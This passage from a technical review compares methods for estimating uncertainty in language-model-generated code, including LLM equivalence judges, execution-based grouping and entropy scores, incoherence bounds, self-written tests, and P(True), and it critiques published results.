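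Similarity between programs also influences the verdicts. o4-mini more often mistook non-equivalent programs for equivalent ones when their CodeBLEU similarity was high. But when Sun and colleagues accounted for several factors at once, actual equivalence affected the verdicts far more than CodeBLEU similarity did. The model is therefore doing much more than measuring textual similarity, although it may still wrongly judge two programs that differ by one character to be equivalent.

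Some small language models are no better than an entailment model at this task. Mistral-7B-Instruct labeled nearly every pair equivalent, including 98% of the non-equivalent Python pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and CodeLlama-7B were almost as bad. Using one of them as a judge would again put nearly all samples in a single group. A developer should therefore test a judge on some pairs whose equivalence is already known before using it.

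More recent models seem to be much stronger, though the evidence is indirect. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Opus-5.5, on 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two small languages designed for the test. Every model gave the right verdict on at least 66% of the pairs. Because the test included no pairs that differed, this result measures only splitting (judging equivalent programs to be different), and a model that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 100%.

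Wang and colleagues also had the models write proofs that a program could check. When the models could revise after feedback from the checker, the two strongest produced accepted proofs for more than 97% of the pairs. When no format was required, the models sometimes reached the right verdict through a faulty argument. In one example, Opus-5.5 correctly judged two versions of a loop equivalent, but its argument assumed two variables were equal at a point where they can differ. A group-based score uses only the verdict, so a bad argument does no harm if the verdict is right. Checked proofs would help more with the dangerous error, since they could prevent a judge from putting programs that differ in the same group. Nobody seems to have tried this on ordinary Python.

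### Weaker judges and the question of borrowed knowledge

Gemini 2.5 Flash solves far more of the Python problems than GPT-4o mini does. When Gemini judges GPT-4o mini's programs, the score could benefit from knowledge that GPT-4o mini doesn't have, and would then reflect Gemini's ability more than GPT-4o mini's uncertainty. Bouchard and colleagues repeated the tests with two other judges, which helps to show whether this happens. The table gives the AUROC of functional entropy on Python.

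| Model that wrote the programs | Judge: Gemini 2.5 Flash | Judge: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Judge: GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.829 | 0.834 | 0.829 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.859 | 0.852 | 0.836 |

GPT-4o mini still reaches 0.836 when it judges its own programs, so outside knowledge accounts for at most a small part of the result, perhaps the remaining 0.023. It also matches Gemini 2.5 Flash at judging programs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is a much stronger model than GPT-4o mini. Deciding whether two programs agree doesn't seem to require being able to write a correct one.

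This fits poorly with GPT-4o mini's 64.5% accuracy in the independent test, but there are several likely reasons. The sampled programs are probably easier to compare, and a score based on ten or more verdicts can still be useful when a fair number of them are wrong. Textual resemblance alone also explains much of the result, since CodeBLEU reached 0.766 on the same model's programs. The judge's ability to reason about behaviour only has to explain the remaining 0.07 needed to reach 0.836.

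Weak judges hurt performance more on SQL. When GPT-4o mini judged Gemini 2.5 Pro's queries, the performance of functional entropy fell by 0.034 and that of the equivalence rate by 0.065. The equivalence rate uses only comparisons with the original program, so it averages fewer verdicts and each wrong one affects it more.

The judge's randomness also adds some noise. When Sun and colleagues repeated each of 900 comparisons three times, o4-mini's verdict changed in 18% of them. Bouchard and colleagues shuffled the order of the samples ten times on sets of 100 problems, since greedy grouping can depend on the order. The AUROC usually varied by 0.02 to 0.04, and by up to 0.07 in one case. The equivalence rate doesn't depend on the order, yet it varied by up to 0.06, so much of the variation probably comes from the judge.

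### Cost and the number of samples

With ten samples, the judge makes ten comparisons if all the programs fall into one group and 55 if each is in its own group. If the original is in the largest group, the 7-3-1 example takes 13 to 15 comparisons, depending on the order. The judge writes only a short label each time, so nearly all the cost comes from reading the programs. The table gives the average cost per Python problem for three of the models, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

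| Model that wrote the programs | Ten samples | Judging |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $0.036 | $0.002–0.010 |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.002 | $0.002–0.009 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $0.005 | $0.009–0.050 |

Bouchard and colleagues describe the cost of judging as modest compared with the cost of sampling, which is true for GPT-4o, but for the two cheaper models judging can cost several times as much as sampling. Gemini 2.5 Flash can write a Python program for about $0.002, no more than it costs to judge GPT-4o mini's samples. A developer with access to Gemini 2.5 Flash would therefore often do better to have it write the program. The method makes more sense when the generating model is already the best available, or when a cheap judge is good enough.

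Five samples work nearly as well as ten and take less compute, since they need only 5 to 15 comparisons. On Python, the AUROC rises steeply from one sample to four and then levels off, and in most settings the AUROC with five samples is within 0.01 to 0.02 of the AUROC with ten.

### Two results that disagree

He and colleagues also tested semantic entropy with a language-model judge grouping the programs, as a baseline for a method that runs them. They used the same benchmark and two of the same models but found far lower AUROCs.

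| | Bouchard and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, GPT-4o mini | 0.859 | 0.607 |
| AUROC, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.857 | 0.639 |
| LiveCodeBench problems | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Pass@1, GPT-4o mini | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Programs compared | 1 original and 10 samples | 10 samples |
| Temperature of the samples | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Not named |
| Prompt | Asks about outputs | Not printed |

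The problem set can't explain the gap, since both studies use the same number of problems and GPT-4o mini solves about as many of them in each. Temperature is unlikely to explain much of it. A lower temperature produces more similar samples, which leaves less variation for a score to measure, but when He and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 0.8, the AUROC of their own scores increased by only about 0.01. A further increase to 1.0 would need a far larger effect to account for a gap of 0.25.

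The formula doesn't explain the gap well either. Both papers compute entropy over groups, and dividing it by a constant doesn't change the ranking. If He and colleagues had weighted the programs by token probability, the comparable result from Bouchard and colleagues for GPT-4o mini would be 0.789, still much higher than 0.607.

The remaining possible causes are the judge and its prompt. A weaker judge probably doesn't explain the result by itself, because using GPT-4o mini to judge its own programs still gave 0.836. The prompt is the more likely cause. He and colleagues write that a language model judged whether programs were equivalent, but their overview of methods lists the equivalence check for semantic entropy as natural-language entailment. Farquhar and colleagues, whose method they cite, prompted GPT-3.5 to decide whether one answer entails another. If He and colleagues used a similar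 prompt for programs, they would have asked the judge whether one program entails another, which is the same ill-defined question an NLI model has to answer.

A column headed "SE" in the same paper also supports this explanation. The paper doesn't define "SE", but the column gives an AUROC of 0.824 for GPT-4o mini. This value changes with the time limit for running programs, so the column probably evaluates plain entropy over groups of programs that behave alike when run. If so, the same samples and formula work well with better groups, and the judge's groups are at fault.

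But the baseline table also has problems. HonestCoder has identical figures for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o mini, including identical AUROCs at each of the three difficulty levels. The two models' semantic-entropy AUROCs are 0.605 and 0.607, and their AUROCs for the paper's main new score are both 0.8442. GPT-3.5-Turbo solves 31% of the problems and GPT-4o mini 49%, so agreement this close across several methods is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Some results for one model may have been calculated from the other's programs, so 0.607 might not be GPT-4o mini's score.

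That possible mix-up doesn't resolve the conflict, because the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite have no such overlap and still differ by about 0.22. The higher figures seem the better guide to what a judge can do when the prompt asks about behaviour, since Bouchard and colleagues printed their prompt, tried three judges and checked the groups by running programs. But they gave all three judges the same prompt, and no other team seems to have repeated the result.

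A direct test would take one saved set of samples, have each judge group them using each prompt, and apply the same entropy formula to every grouping. It should also count the groups each judge forms per problem. If the lower-scoring judge mostly formed one group, it failed in the same way as the NLI model. If it formed nine or ten, it split nearly everything. Either mistake would push the AUROC towards 0.5, so we can't tell from the published score which one occurred.

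## Comparing programs by what they do when run

When a language model judges whether two programs behave alike, it is predicting their behavior and can be wrong. Unlike sentences, programs can be run and their results compared. Methods that do this avoid the model's mistakes, but they depend heavily on the choice of inputs.

### Searching for an input that separates two programs

Sharma and David group programs using symbolic execution, which runs a program on a symbol that stands for any value instead of on a specific value such as an age of 65. Symbolic execution records the conditions that lead down each path through the program, such as "age greater than 60". The method then searches for a specific input on which two programs give different results.

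In the passenger task, one such input is a list containing `0000000000F7512`. The passenger's age is 75, so a correct program returns 1. The three codegen-6B-mono programs read parts of the phone number instead of the age, so they get only zeros and return 0.

No tool can search every path of every program, so the researchers gave CrossHair, an analysis tool for Python, ten seconds to look for a difference between each pair of programs. If it found none, they put the two programs in the same group. They put each invalid program in its own group.

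A difference that the tool finds on a valid input is real, but failing to find one proves little, especially for programs with many paths. The method therefore errs mostly by grouping programs that behave differently, which raises confidence in wrong code. If program A matches B and B matches C, all three also end up in one group, even if the tool found an input on which A and C behave differently.

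### The printed entropy formula

For the passenger task, the three correct programs form one group and the three wrong ones form three groups. The next step is to turn the groups into a score, and here the paper's formula differs from the usual one. It reads

$$H = -\sum_{c} \log p(c \mid x),$$

while Shannon entropy, which semantic entropy uses, multiplies each logarithm by its probability before adding them up.

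The three wrong programs have probabilities of 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001. The printed formula gives about 17.0 with natural logarithms (the paper's 7.4 uses base-10 logarithms), which makes the model look very uncertain. Shannon entropy is only 0.005, out of a maximum of 1.10 for three groups, so by that measure the model looks almost certain.

The difference comes from rare groups, which add little to Shannon entropy, but in the printed formula a group adds more the rarer it is. Sharma and David also tested a version that uses an equal weight of 1/5 for each of the five sampled programs instead of token probabilities. The table shows both formulas' values for this version.

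| Group sizes | Printed formula | Shannon entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 1.83 | 0.50 |
| 3, 2 | 1.43 | 0.67 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 3.73 | 0.95 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 3.44 | 1.05 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 8.05 | 1.61 |

With equal weights, the printed formula roughly counts the groups. Among cases with the same number of groups, it rates an uneven split as more uncertain than an even one, when it should do the opposite. The experiments may have used the standard formula, since the error could just as easily be only in the write-up. If they used the printed one, the reported correlations mostly reflect the number of groups.

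### How strong the correlation is

On easy problems with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the correlation of −0.56 with the share of tests passed came from weighting by length-normalised probabilities. Equal weights gave −0.51, so the method works almost as well on models that don't reveal token probabilities. For codegen-6B-mono, the correlation was −0.24 with length-normalised probabilities and −0.31 with equal weights.

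The paper calls the correlation strong in its abstract and conclusion, weak in its list of contributions, and both in its discussion. This is partly because it tests two methods, one based on entropy and the other on mutual information. The mutual-information method shows the model its earlier answer, asks again and measures how much the new answer depends on the old one. Its correlation on the easy problems was a weak −0.22 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. For the entropy method, "moderate" would be fair on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, where uncertainty accounts for about 30% of the variation in tests passed. On codegen-6B-mono it accounts for less than 10%.

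Sharma and David also used the scores to decide when to withhold an answer. They counted a program as correct if it passed more than 90% of its tests, removed some of the wrong answers to balance the data, chose the threshold on half of the problems and tested it on the other half. The decision was right 81.2% of the time with length-normalised probabilities and 77.8% with equal weights. A threshold on the model's own probability for its answer was right 36.5% of the time.

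The paper reports that wrong programs got through in 0.01% of cases, and gives 0.02% elsewhere. Neither can be a percentage of this benchmark, since one problem out of 831 is 0.12%. The 0.01 is probably a fraction, meaning 1%. If so, the shares of right decisions, withheld correct programs and accepted wrong ones add up to 99.7% for the length-normalised version, instead of 98.7%. An error rate of 1% is still low, but the policy achieves it partly by withholding correct programs, which it did in 17.5% of all cases.

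Symbolic grouping did much worse when *Code Is More Than Text* tested it on five newer open models and four Python benchmarks. Its average AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.70, and for every model it was below both CodeBLEU scores in the same comparison. It is surprising that a method based on behaviour did worse than one based on textual overlap. The time limit may explain this. If the tool often runs out of time on these problems, it will put most programs in one group, much as an entailment model does. Counting the groups per problem would show whether this happened.

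### Execution signatures

A simpler approach is to run every program on the same fixed inputs. The list of outputs and errors that a program produces is its execution signature, and programs with identical signatures form a group. The table shows the signatures of the correct passenger program and the three wrong ones on three inputs, each a list with one passenger.

| Characters the program reads as the age | Phone 0000000000, age 75 | Phone 0100000000, age 30 | Phone 0610000000, age 30 |
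|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 13 (correct) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 to 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 and 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four signatures differ, so each program gets its own group. With only the first input, the three wrong programs would form a majority group, which would look like confidence. An invalid input would separate the programs even less. On a list containing the word "hello", all four programs crash with the same error when converting text to a number, so they would appear to agree.

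He and colleagues run ten sampled programs on ten inputs. They create the inputs by fuzzing, which here means repeatedly changing the values in the benchmark's test inputs while keeping their types. On LiveCodeBench, these inputs reached more than 91% of the lines in the sampled programs. But between 20% and 27% of the runs crashed, and a crash reveals less about what a program computes than an output does.

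### Adding a distance between groups

Ordinary entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups, so it treats two programs that differ on one input in ten the same as two that differ on all ten. He et al. therefore measure the distance $d_{ij}$ between groups $i$ and $j$ as their average disagreement over the inputs. The disagreement on an input is 0 if the outputs are equal and 1 if they differ or only one program crashes. If both crash, it is 0.8 when the types of error differ and still 0.6 when they match, because the same error can have different causes.

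Their first score, semantic distance entropy (SDE), covers all pairs of groups. If $p_i$ is the share of programs in group $i$, then

$$\text{SDE} = \sum_{i<j} p_i\,p_j\,d_{ij}.$$

The dominant version (DSDE) measures only how far the other groups are from the group $c^*$ that contains the program shown to the user:

$$\text{DSDE} = \sum_{i \ne c^*} p_i\,d_{c^*,i}.$$

Suppose three groups hold 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of the programs, and the user sees a program from the largest. The distance is 0.1 between the two larger groups, 1.0 between the largest and the smallest, and 0.9 between the two smaller groups. Then SDE is 0.018 + 0.060 + 0.027 = 0.105, and DSDE is 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.13. If every distance were 1, SDE would be 0.27 and DSDE 0.40. Shannon entropy is 0.90 in both cases.

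DSDE also depends on which program is shown to the user. With the original distances, it would rise from 0.13 to 0.87 if that program came from the smallest group. When every distance is 1, DSDE is the share of programs outside the group containing the program shown, so it nearly equals one minus the equivalence rate used with language-model judges.

### What the distances add

On LiveCodeBench, DSDE had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.84 for four models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to Claude Opus 4.5. SDE's AUROC was 0.01 to 0.02 lower. The possible mix-up between the two GPT models doesn't affect the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.808) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.825).

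He and colleagues credit the graded distance for the improvement over older methods, but in their results most of it seems to come from running the programs. For GPT-4o mini, what appears to be plain entropy over the same groups has an AUROC of 0.824, compared with 0.826 for SDE and 0.844 for DSDE. The distance helps more in predicting how many tests a program passes, where the correlations are −0.54 for entropy, −0.59 for SDE and −0.62 for DSDE. This makes sense, because the distance measures how many inputs the programs disagree on.

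The paper illustrates the benefit with two tasks, in each of which the ten programs split into groups of eight and two. One task is to replace every digit of a number with its largest digit and add up the results. Two programs crash on negative numbers, so the distance is 0.1, and the program shown to the user is correct. The task's examples are all positive, so negative numbers may well not be valid inputs. The other task is to simulate pouring water between a mug and a glass. There, the two groups disagree on every input and all the programs are wrong.

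DSDE is 0.02 for the digit task and 0.80 for the water task. The difference comes partly from the distances and partly from which program the user sees. That program is in the group of eight in the digit task and in the group of two in the water task, so even with every distance set to 1, DSDE would be 0.20 and 0.80. SDE doesn't depend on which program the user sees, so it gives a cleaner comparison, with 0.016 for the digit task and 0.16 for the water task.

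The method is also faster than semantic entropy with a language-model judge. With GPT-4o mini, it takes about 5.7 seconds per task, including 3 seconds to generate the programs, compared with about 13 seconds for semantic entropy. With three programs and three inputs, it takes about 2 seconds and still reaches an AUROC of 0.783.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the inputs start from the benchmark's tests, and a developer who needs an uncertainty score often has none. When He and colleagues instead guessed the input types from the function's interface and generated random values, DSDE fell from 0.844 to 0.787 on LiveCodeBench. The largest drop was 0.087, for SDE on C++ programs. At the lower DSDE score, running programs is no better than having a good judge compare them, since Bouchard and colleagues reported 0.859 for functional entropy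 with the same model and benchmark, though on different samples.

### A text formula with a new matrix

Ren and colleagues also use partial agreement between programs, but they put it into a formula developed for text, from *Kernel Language Entropy* by Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues. Semantic entropy places two answers either in the same group or in different groups, so it treats "apple" and "granny smith" as being as different as "apple" and "house". To improve on this, *Kernel Language Entropy* builds a table of similarities between every pair of answers and computes its von Neumann entropy, a measure from quantum physics.

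Let $W$ be an $N \times N$ matrix that holds the similarity of each pair of answers, with 1 for an answer compared with itself. Dividing by $N$ gives $\rho = W/N$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of $\rho$ add up to 1, and their entropy is

$$-\sum_{k} \lambda_k \log \lambda_k.$$

For two answers with similarity $w$, the eigenvalues are $(1+w)/2$ and $(1-w)/2$. If $w = 0.9$, they are 0.95 and 0.05, and the entropy is 0.20. If $w = 0$, both are 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69. Ordinary semantic entropy would give 0.69 in both cases if it placed the answers in separate groups.

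When every similarity is either 0 or 1 and the answers fall into separate groups, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the answers. Eleven programs in groups of 7, 3 and 1 then have an entropy of 0.86, the same value functional entropy gives. Nikitin and colleagues prove more generally that a suitable matrix reproduces semantic entropy for any grouping.

For text, an NLI model supplies the similarities, which are then smoothed. Ren and colleagues skip the smoothing and fill the matrix by running the programs. Each entry is the share of inputs on which two programs return the same value or raise the same type of error. Half of the 20 inputs are boundary values, such as zero, −1 and an empty list. The model writes the other half as typical examples, without expected outputs. The final score is the entropy divided by its maximum, $\log N$.

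The table compares this score with entropy over ROUGE-L groups from the same study. It gives the AUROC averaged over eight models.

| Score | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs | CodeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann entropy from execution | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| ROUGE-L groups | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.39 |

The gain is large everywhere except on the small QuixBugs set, but it doesn't show that the von Neumann formula is needed. Ren and colleagues argue that a plain average of the matrix would lose information about how the programs cluster, but they don't include one among their baselines. The small difference between SDE and plain entropy in the other study suggests that the choice of formula matters less than the data in the matrix.

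Programs that time out need a special rule. Ren and colleagues count two programs that both exceed five seconds on an input as disagreeing, because their outputs are unknown. One HumanEval task asks how many n-digit numbers start or end with 1. A model solved it by checking every n-digit number, which is logically correct but takes nine billion checks when n is 10. The programs timed out and the uncertainty score was high, although they all did the same thing. The warning may still be useful to a developer who needs a fast program. When its search runs out of time, symbolic grouping instead treats the programs as the same.

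### Checking the correlation of −0.98

The most striking number in the study by Ren and colleagues is a rank correlation of up to −0.987 between uncertainty and pass@1, for GPT-4.1 mini on HumanEval. They describe pass@1 here as a yes-or-no label for whether the returned program passes. With such a label, a correlation this strong is nearly impossible. If a share $p$ of the problems passes and every problem has a different uncertainty score, the rank correlation can't exceed

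$$\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

in absolute value. The maximum is 0.87, when half the problems pass. GPT-4.1 mini passes 94%, so its limit is about 0.41. Only a very large number of tied scores could raise the correlation to 0.987.

The researchers probably used the share of each problem's 100 sampled programs that pass. Their average pass@1 for this model is 94.14%, or 154.4 of HumanEval's 164 problems. That can't come from testing one program per problem, which would give a whole number of solved problems.

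If so, the uncertainty score and the pass rate come from the same samples. On a task with one right output per input, all the correct programs belong to the same group. If 95 of 100 programs are correct, that group has 95% of the samples and the entropy is low. If 60 are correct, the entropy is higher. As long as most samples are correct, the score almost has to follow the pass rate. Recovering the pass rate without knowing the right answers is still impressive, but the result isn't comparable with the −0.56 of Sharma and David, who measured how many tests a single program passed.

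The AUROC has a different problem because it uses the same lenient "solved" label that affected the ROUGE-L results on CodeNet. If one program is correct and 99 varied ones are wrong, the problem is labeled solved, so the high uncertainty it should receive counts as a mistake. The AUROC therefore probably understates how well the score would predict whether a given program is correct. This would also explain why GPT-4.1 mini has a correlation of −0.987 on HumanEval but an AUROC of only 0.84.

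The label may also affect how many samples the method seems to need. In a separate sensitivity analysis, AUROC fell from 0.782 with 100 programs to 0.765 with 25 and 0.635 with five. Generating the programs and inputs takes 55 seconds for 100 programs and 22 seconds for 25, while running the programs takes less than a tenth of a second. For most purposes, 25 programs would be the better choice.

### Disagreement as proof of error

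These scores are useful because disagreement usually goes with errors. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this into a mathematical guarantee. They define incoherence $\mathcal{I}$ as the chance that two programs, sampled independently for the same task, give different outputs on a random input. The error $\mathcal{E}$ is the chance that a sampled program gives a wrong output on such an input. Then

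$$\mathcal{I} \le 2\,\mathcal{E}.$$

If two programs give different outputs for the same input, they can't both be right. So the chance that they disagree is at most the chance that at least one is wrong, which is at most $2\mathcal{E}$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the average program's error rate. If two programs disagree on 30% of random inputs, the average program is wrong on at least 15% of inputs.

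The guarantee works in one direction only. Programs that all make the same mistake have an incoherence of zero, whatever their error.

Leaving aside the special values for crashes, two sampled programs picked at random, with replacement, disagree with a probability of exactly twice the SDE. This probability is the incoherence, so SDE is a lower limit on the average error of the sampled programs. In the three-group example, SDE was 0.105, so the incoherence is 0.21 and the programs are wrong on at least 10.5% of inputs on average.

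On LiveCodeBench, He and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.69 for the tool of Valentin and colleagues, compared with 0.79 to 0.83 for SDE. This gap is hard to understand, because two scores that are nearly proportional should rank programs in nearly the same order. The tool uses 1,000 inputs instead of 10 and handles crashes differently, but neither difference seems enough to explain the gap. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against incoherence.

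Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on HumanEval and 426 checked MBPP tasks, with ten programs per task. Among tasks where they found any error, the programs disagreed on 69% of MBPP tasks and 66% of HumanEval tasks, averaged over the models. Where the programs all agreed, the average error was still 19% on MBPP, compared with 30% over all tasks, and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 11%. Agreement is therefore much more reassuring on HumanEval, possibly because MBPP's task descriptions are less clear.

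Sampling more programs improves error detection more than running them on more inputs. For GPT-4o on MBPP, comparing two programs detected 40% of the tasks with errors, comparing ten detected 72%, and comparing fifty detected 81%, though fifty cost five times as much as ten. Increasing the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 raised detection only from 68% to 74%. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 adds almost no cost and helped as much as extra programs, increasing detection from 54% to 81%.

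The paper says that the method produces no false positives. If each input has exactly one correct output, this is true for the task as a whole but not for each program. If nine programs are right and one is wrong, the method correctly reports that the model sometimes fails on the task, but a developer who has one of the nine correct programs would still get a warning.

A lack of disagreement can also give a guarantee, though a limited one. If $n$ independent trials, each with two new programs and a new input, show no disagreement, then incoherence is at most $\epsilon$ with confidence $1 - \delta$, provided that

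$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1 - \epsilon)}.$$

Establishing with 95% confidence that incoherence is at most 1% requires 299 trials and 598 programs. Valentin and colleagues reuse the same ten programs to save money, so their guarantee covers only those ten, not everything the model might write. It also doesn't cover mistakes the programs share.

### Tests that the model writes itself

The methods above compare programs with each other. *Code Is More Than Text* also scores a single program by the share of model-written tests it fails, with a higher share meaning more uncertainty. The model writes ten tests with expected outputs from the task description, without access to the program or the official tests.

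Tests written by the model can catch mistakes that comparing programs misses. In the passenger task, a model could write a test with one passenger aged 75 and an expected result of 1. A program that reads the phone number would fail it, even if every other sampled program read the phone number too. The model only has to understand one example to write the test, which may be easier than getting the indices right for every string. But if the model has misunderstood the task, its tests are likely to repeat the mistake.

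Over the same five open models and four benchmarks, using tests the model wrote itself gave an average AUROC of 0.74 to 0.76, depending on the model. The best text-based baseline for each model ranged from 0.67 to 0.73. The method needs only one program and a set of tests, so it took 3.1 seconds per HumanEval problem for Qwen3-14B, less than half as long as sampling and comparing programs. With only ten tests, many programs get the same score, so the method can't rank them finely.

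The paper combines this signal with the five highest token entropies and the agreement between plans. It converts each score to a rank between 0 and 1, then adds the ranks with weights of 0.4 for tests, 0.4 for plans and 0.2 for entropy. The combined score had an average AUROC of 0.776 over the five models, compared with 0.696 for the best text-based baseline. Self-written tests alone averaged 0.752, so they account for about 0.056 of the 0.080 improvement.

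An experiment on MBPP with Qwen3-Coder-30B shows the same thing. The table gives the AUROC when the researchers removed one signal at a time.

| Signals used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.748 |
| Without token entropy | 0.746 |
| Without plans | 0.739 |
| Without self-written tests | 0.617 |

On MBPP, removing the tests from the combination lowers performance by 0.131, while removing either of the other two components lowers it by less than 0.01. The difference is probably smaller on the other benchmarks, where token entropy is stronger. Still, a developer who can run code would get most of the benefit from the tests alone. The combination is also less practical because it ranks each program against others, so a developer needs a collection of earlier scores before rating a new program.

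### Where running the programs falls short

Matching outputs on a sample of inputs don't prove that two programs are equivalent, and Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, implies that no algorithm can decide equivalence for all programs. In practice, the quality of the inputs matters more than this theoretical limit. On a sample of 50 tasks, He and colleagues found no clear gain from increasing the number of inputs from 10 to 1,000. If a fault appears only when a list contains duplicates, a thousand lists without duplicates won't reveal it. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that weak inputs can cause programs that behave differently to be grouped together, which makes uncertainty look too low.

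Some tasks also have several valid outputs. Suppose a task asks for any two numbers in a list that add up to 10. One correct program may return 4 and 6, and another 3 and 7. Their execution signatures differ even though both programs are right, so the guarantee about incoherence no longer holds. A method can instead check whether each output meets the task's requirements, as He and colleagues did for BigCodeBench, but someone then has to turn those requirements into code.

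Finally, code from a language model needs to run in a restricted environment, or sandbox, because it may delete files, contact other computers or never finish. Ren and colleagues ran each program in a separate, restricted process with a time limit, which is manageable for short Python functions. *Code Is More Than Text* left self-written tests out of its experiments on C++, Java, Go and JavaScript because a common sandbox for all four was too complex. Code that depends on a company's database or a paid online service may not run in a sandbox at all, and a developer would then have to rely on a language-model judge, text similarity or token probabilities.

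## Asking the model how sure it is of its own code

A developer who can't run a program can also ask the model that wrote it whether it is correct. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the answer "True", and verbalised confidence is a confidence level the model writes in words or numbers. Neither method compares texts, so neither should fail on code for the same reason as grouping programs with an NLI model. But both depend on how well the model can check a program, and results vary widely between models and tasks.

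### The two prompts

In the original P(True) prompt from Kadavath and colleagues, the options are "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the score is the probability of "(A)". Later versions usually take the probability of the word "True" instead.

A model may also give some probability to tokens that are neither "True" nor "False", such as the start of an explanation. For this reason Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, also tested a normalised version:

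$$\frac{p(\text{True})}{p(\text{True}) + p(\text{False})}.$$

If "True" has a probability of 0.30 and "False" 0.10, the raw score is 0.30 and the normalised score is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, normalising cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.19 but raised the AUROC only from 0.73 to 0.74, because the probability given to other answers had distorted the scores without much affecting their order.

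The format of verbalised confidence varies more. Bouchard and colleagues used six levels, from "No chance" (counted as 0%) to "Almost certain" (100%). For question answering, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) prompts the model to reason first and then give a digit from 0 to 9, or one of "low", "medium" and "high".

A scale with few levels produces many ties, which limit the AUROC as they do with NLI groups. If a model answers "almost certain" for 95% of its correct programs and 75% of its wrong ones, and chooses the next level down for the rest, the AUROC is only 0.60. P(True) can still separate programs at the top of the scale, because one can score 0.999 and another 0.98.

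### What checking a program involves

A model needs one fact, which appears many times in its training data, to judge whether Paris is the capital of France. A program, however, is correct only if it gives the right output for every valid input. To find an error, the model has to think of an input that makes the program fail and trace what the program does with that input. The FindMax function shown earlier crashes on an empty list, so a reviewer who tries only ordinary lists will accept it. In the passenger task, almost any input exposes the error, but the tracing is easy to get wrong because Python counts characters from zero, which means the age is in `s[11:13]`, not `s[10:12]`.

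P(True) takes its score from the first token of the reply, so the model can't write out any reasoning about the code first. A prompt can let the model reason before it answers, but the final "True" or "False" will then mostly repeat the conclusion of that reasoning, so its probability is likely to be close to 0 or 1. Reasoning also doesn't help if the model misreads the task both when writing the program and when checking it.

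### Early results on code

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tested P(True) on HumanEval coding problems, trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics and filling in missing words. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct substantially more often than answers overall, and this gap grew with model size. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 0.5 for most answers. Adding 20 examples mainly improved calibration and had less effect on how well P(True) ranked answers.

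They also showed the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them. This helped considerably on short answers but less on HumanEval and school mathematics, probably because agreement is easy to see among short answers. If "Thomas Jefferson" appears twice in a list of five names, the model can treat the repetition as a vote for that answer. Five programs may all look different, so the model would first have to work out which of them do the same thing.

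P(True) had one advantage over comparing samples. The model judges one program at a time, so it isn't penalised for variety among its correct programs. When the researchers measured the entropy of sampled answers without grouping them, this score got worse on HumanEval as the models got larger. The larger models solved more problems but often wrote several different correct programs, which looked like uncertainty.

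In 2024, Spiess and colleagues compared self-assessment with token probabilities on three kinds of coding task. The table gives the AUROC for GPT-3.5. The last two columns cover completing a missing line in real Python projects and repairing one-line bugs in Java.

| Score | HumanEval | MBPP | Line completion | Bug repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
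| P(True), normalised | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

P(True) matched the token probabilities on whole functions but was close to guessing on single lines, perhaps because a line's correctness depends on the rest of the project, most of which the model couldn't see. The bug-repair figures are rough because they come from 120 bugs, of which GPT-3.5 fixed only 23. Verbalised confidence was weak on every task, and on HumanEval even the length of the program did better, with an AUROC of 0.64. Verbalised confidence was worse still for the two other models, OpenAI's Codex and Salesforce's CodeGen2, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.52 on every task.

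On line completion, adding marked examples to the prompt helped only when they resembled the completion being judged. With five similar completions, each marked as right or wrong, GPT-3.5's Brier score improved from 0.25 to 0.20. With five random ones, it worsened to 0.29. Always giving the average success rate as the confidence would have scored 0.22.

### Results on Python with newer models

P(True) did much better with the newer models that Bouchard and colleagues tested on LiveCodeBench.

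| Model | AUROC, P(True) | AUROC, verbalised | ECE, P(True) | ECE, verbalised | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.815 | 0.716 | 0.087 | 0.060 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.771 | 0.795 | 0.111 | 0.072 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.830 | 0.597 | 0.210 | 0.260 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.824 | 0.681 | 0.300 | 0.303 | 0.56 |
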